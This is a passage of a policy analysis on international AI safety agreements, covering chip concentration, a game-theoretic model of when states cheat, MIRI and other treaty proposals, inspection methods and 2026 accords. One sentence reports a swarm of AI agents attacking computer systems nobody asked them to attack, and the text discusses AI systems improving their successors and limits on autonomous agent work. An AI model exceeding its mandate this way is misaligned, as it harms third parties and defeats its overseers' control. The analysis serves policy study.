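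Abiri's third point is the strongest. An American lead does not protect Americans from an American system that its developer cannot control, or from someone who steals the system's weights. But if a rival would build the same system a few months later without any precautions, a country achieves little by stopping alone. Each government can then use the other's recklessness as an excuse not to stop, just as a host can argue that "someone else will host it anyway".

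### How long will exit stay difficult?

AI chip production will probably remain concentrated for the rest of this decade. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is below 4 percent, and it could fall to about 1 percent through 2028 if the company had to rely on Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its share would reach only about 11 percent. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap by 2030. Other newcomers would also need years to build factories.

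These figures describe the race for the best model. The gap with Nvidia matters less if a safety rule aims to keep reckless people from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a virus. Huawei's output for 2026 alone exceeds everything xAI had at the end of 2025. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a report by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

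The number of chips needed for a given ability also keeps falling as methods improve. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models need to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous ability takes a training run on 50,000 chips today. At that rate it would take 6,250 in two years and fewer than 800 in four, even if chips got no faster. Satellites can see the large data centre needed to run 50,000 chips, but a single smuggler could supply 800, and they could fit in an ordinary office building.

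If the rate holds, control of chips can keep a new ability within a few companies for perhaps two to four years, though open weights can cut that to months. The rate could slow, and the most dangerous abilities may always appear first in the largest models. Frontier training will probably stay hard to move until about 2030, while each ability it produces becomes available elsewhere much sooner. A rule on chips can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability long enough for other countries to prepare defences, provided the United States and China both prevent the weights from being published or stolen.

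## Would states join an AI safety agreement and stay in it?

Slowing the spread of dangerous AI depends on both the United States and China, but each government would be tempted to let the other hold back alone. A government that secretly kept training stronger models might gain a lasting lead over its rival, but it would also raise the risk of a catastrophe that would harm its own people too. It will break an agreement if it judges that the better chance of leading outweighs the added risk.

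### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025) put this comparison into a formula in *Part III*, the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". This is a proposed secure processor for AI chips that could prove what a chip had been doing or stop it from doing forbidden work. They imagine two powers that have agreed to restrain AI development. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race for the lead.

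Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. The value of cheating depends on three numbers:

- v is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe.
- r is the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- w is the chance that the side that cheats first wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. Cheating is therefore worth v(1 − r)w, and a state keeps the agreement as long as

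v(1 − r)w < 1.

A state cheats when vw − 1 is greater than rvw. Here, vw − 1 is what it would gain by cheating if the race were safe, and rvw is how much the risk of catastrophe reduces that gain.

In their example, Aarne and Petrie set v at 1.5 and r at 10 percent. A state that valued territory and resources purely by quantity might value winning 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation, while one content with its present position would value the two about equally. The 10 percent is roughly in line with the survey of 2,778 AI researchers mentioned earlier, since a race without coordination is presumably more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

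With these numbers, a state gains by cheating only if w is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. A state with a 60 percent chance of winning would get 0.81 by cheating, so it keeps the agreement. A state with an 80 percent chance would get 1.08, so it cheats. The chance of winning depends mainly on how long the violation stays secret. If the other side notices within days, the cheater has little more than an even chance, but a secret project that runs for a year or two could build a large lead.

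### How beliefs about the risk change the answer

The table shows how high a state's chance of winning must be before cheating pays, for different beliefs about the danger of a race.

| Believed risk of catastrophe | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 | Winning is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 70% | 53% | 21% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% | 22% |
| 20% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
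| 35% | Never pays | 77% | 31% |
| 60% | Never pays | Never pays | 50% |

A government that rates winning at 1.5 becomes less likely to cheat as its estimate of the risk rises, and above a one-third risk it would not cheat even if certain to win. A government that rates winning at 5 would cheat at almost any plausible level of risk, because the side that cheats first should have at least an even chance of winning. Evidence of danger will therefore do little to restrain a government that badly wants to dominate.

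Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. Suppose two states each value winning at 1.5, and each has a 75 percent chance of winning if it cheats first. The state that puts the risk at 20 percent would get an expected 0.90 by cheating, so it keeps its word. The state that puts the risk at 5 percent would get an expected 1.07, so it cheats. As with the unilateralist's curse, the less worried government determines the outcome for both.

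A state may also cheat because it suspects the other side of cheating. With the original numbers and a 70 percent chance of winning for whoever cheats first, cheating alone is worth 0.945, and staying honest while the other side cheats is worth 0.405. If both cheat at once and have even chances, each gets 0.675. A state that fully trusts its rival stays honest, because mutual honesty is worth 1. But if it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is already cheating, honesty is worth 0.881 and cheating is worth 0.891. Inspectors therefore have to reassure honest states as well as catch dishonest ones.

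The model makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are. It values losing to a rival no higher than a catastrophe, although most governments would rather live under a rival's dominance than see their people die. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state with a 70 percent chance of winning would get 1.03 by cheating, so it would break an agreement that it keeps in the original model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem and also point out that a state with an enormous lead could give up part of it to develop AI more carefully, so a high risk would not always deter it.

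The same formula applies to joining, except that one side usually starts ahead. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and puts the risk at 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to it and an equal agreement is worth 1, so it will refuse the agreement. It would accept if it put the risk above about 17 percent, or if the follower offered concessions worth more than 0.08. The follower, with a 20 percent chance of winning, would get only 0.27 from racing, so it does better by signing. American chip controls on China widen this difference, making an agreement more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States.

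### What each proposal would do about a refusal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, propose a strict agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if companies built it using methods similar to today's. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt.

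*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find an unacceptable risk. It also describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for a club of states that an international body certifies as meeting common standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and a slower pace, with their governments' support. He also wants those governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

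| Proposal | Who has to be in it | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | The US, China and the main chip-making countries | It gets no AI chips and may face sanctions; if it pursues superintelligence, members may sabotage or seize its hardware |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The US and China | No set penalty; members try to attract it with trade and shared benefits |
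| Certification club | Preferably the US and China | Members restrict trade in AI products with it |
| Club of democracies | The US and its allies | Members keep advanced chips from it and go on negotiating |

MIRI's agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

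The MIRI Technical Governance Team has explained why it worries so much about non-members. One reckless project could undo every member's restraint. Non-members could also weaken the agreement well before that:

- AI researchers could move there, or members could hide forbidden projects there.
- Their scientists could find ways to train dangerous models with fewer chips.
- Their companies, free of safety costs, could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments against joining.
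- Members would have to pay to watch them, a cost that might put off small countries in particular.

If a non-member made a dash for superintelligence and members doubted that they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

The team would first try to win these states over by offering access to supervised computing power, technical help and money towards monitoring costs. If a state still refused, members would ban imports of its AI services and normally refuse to sell it AI chips. The draft is stricter still about chipmaking machines, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can produce chips for many. Even sales of these machines to members would need unanimous approval from the agreement's executive council, since a buyer could build up an industry and then withdraw.

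A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, whereas the nuclear treaty requires only three months' notice. It would also remain subject to "protective actions", which start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks and seizing or disabling hardware.

These actions are the least convincing part of the plan. The team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, but North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions, and inspectors have been unable to check Iran's bombed sites. A country that never signed would not have consented to having its data centres seized, and members could not count on the Security Council to authorise force. Members would also be very unlikely to attack a state with nuclear weapons. Refusing to sell chips is more promising, because few companies make them.

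The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would be easier to join. Government AI safety institutes would set a training compute threshold and audit models above it, and members would have to pause development of any model the institutes found unacceptably risky. A country that expected its models to pass would give up little by signing. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. A government could therefore dispute the test behind a finding it disliked, and it would also be the one responsible for enforcing a pause on its own developers.

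A certification club resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban. The club would put pressure on a country that sells AI products abroad, but much less on one that builds AI for its own army or domestic companies. Its members would also need to make up a large market. Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive to join could be powerful if the leading AI states, such as the United States and China, took part.

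A club of democracies could start without China, but it would then have to stay ahead of China. *America First*, a Substack essay, argues that the United States might be able to slow down alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that domestic rules might be enough for a time if export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead.

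The disagreement is largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would last. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and, if China insisted on racing, resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American–Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would probably provide a couple of years.

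### What inspectors would have to show

A state can safely hold back only if its rival cannot gain a decisive lead before anyone notices. Inspectors can miss some violations and still prevent such a lead. In Aarne and Petrie's example, they need to find cheating early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning below 74 percent.

Scher and Thiergart consider three things that inspectors might verify, namely where AI chips are, whether they are being used for a large training run, and whether the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses. To locate the chips, inspectors could start by counting them in data centres and installing cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Later, chips might report their own location, but engineers would first have to make them harder to tamper with.

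Inspectors could check for a banned training run by accounting for how a data centre's chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. By the MIRI draft's figures, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 280,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of the month's chip-hours to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.6 percent.

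Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match, but that requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which is hard to build. A simpler method, which would not require inspectors to see any code, is to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they run a finished one, so the groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together.

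Countries would also have to trust the security hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 5,000 it would be over 99 percent, but with ten only 1 percent. Sampling would therefore detect tampering meant to equip a secret data centre more reliably than tampering meant to steal a finished model, which might take only one compromised device.

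Hidden chips are harder to rule out. According to the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find one with 10,000. The draft describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and potentially quite difficult below 100. Better training methods also keep reducing the number of chips that a project needs. An analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that developers who are catching up may improve their training efficiency 60-fold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need fewer than 170 a year later.

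This is why MIRI's agreement restricts some AI research as well as training. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce fairly than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper.

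A state could also spread one training run across many small sites, so inspectors might have to watch places that look harmless individually. Most of the technical methods Scher and Thiergart describe need years of further work, though they think physical access could often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests more targeted checks on AI systems that design their successors. Inspectors could audit the jobs that use the most computing power and limit how long AI agents work on their own.

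Even perfect inspection would only reveal a violation, and the cheater would still have its chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider chips that enforce the rules themselves. These would make cheating harder, but a state that found a flaw could race ahead while its rivals' chips still held them back. Governments would also have to decide who controls the rules. If the chips needed regular authorisation from two of three powers, two of them could threaten to shut down the third's AI industry. A state that feared this might refuse to join even if it accepted the safety limits.

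### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

In the statement "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no single company or country can slow down alone.

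Amodei's first essay followed in September. He worried that AI systems were increasingly building their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI soon supported a slower pace.

Amodei ranked the agreements that the United States might reach with its adversaries from the easiest to the hardest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the first three:

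1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors.
4. A full pause.

The order depends on how much each state would give up. No government needs a public chatbot that helps terrorists, so banning one would not set any state back in the race. A speed limit would affect the race itself, though Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage. But an agreement may be hard to verify even if states sign it readily. Governments banned biological weapons in the 1970s and still have no inspectors to enforce the ban.

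On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, and the signatories called the accord "morally binding" while leaving room for later legislation (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*). The promises include independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks the accord risks its reputation, but its compliant rivals have no legal remedy.

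Some companies went further and made agreements with outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) states that the company can ask them to delay publication. These arrangements could make later promises easier to check, but so far each company has negotiated its own terms.

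Amodei proposed a legal speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also said it was delaying part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The difference between the two waiting periods gives a rough idea of how much competition limits voluntary restraint, because Anthropic wants its rivals under the same obligation before it accepts the longer wait.

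Governments have agreed on less. In July, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argued that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to discuss a slower pace in their September talks on AI. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in September and again in November. Amodei's second essay welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either trains.

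On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings of serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so the Call binds few of the governments whose restraint would matter most. It still reaches some American developers, because companies could sign without their government.

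Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Neither proposal has yet produced a text for states to sign.

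### The case against an agreement

Sceptics doubt that a leading state would ever bind itself. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to verify Beijing's compliance, and whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Amodei, who shares some of these doubts, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second essay, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

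Aarne and Petrie's model suggests that a leader may still have a reason to sign if it takes the danger seriously. A slowdown that applied equally to both sides could also preserve its lead. The United States has already held back its own developers when officials saw a security threat. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. But the government could reverse those decisions at any time, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a treaty binding it for years.

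China's doubts, as the follower, may be harder to answer. A permanent freeze would lock in its disadvantage, and a promise to share the benefits of AI depends on the leader's good faith. China might reasonably ask for something it could use at once, such as more chips for approved work in monitored data centres. Granting this would reverse the American policy of keeping advanced chips from China, a policy Anthropic wants to tighten.

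Another objection is that verification is too intrusive. Inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets, and a government could misuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge both dangers, and their draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. They also argue that superintelligence could give one to ten people unmatched power, which would threaten freedom more than inspections would. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the surveillance and gain little from it.

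Critics also suspect that the companies calling for rules want to protect themselves from competition. When Amodei proposed in June that the government be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. In September the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

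One way to test the charge is to see who would pay for each rule. Anthropic's waiting period and training delay cost Anthropic money, while a ban on selling advanced chips to China mostly hurts its competitors. Safety tests with a fixed price burden small companies most. A $20 million audit adds 20 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.2 percent to the cost of a $10 billion run. A rule that applies only above a high compute threshold exempts most small developers.

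A complete halt would protect the leading companies more than any of these rules would. MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models but forbid training new ones on the same scale, so companies that already had the best models would face no new competitors. Governments could limit that advantage by regulating prices or requiring those companies to offer access on equal terms.
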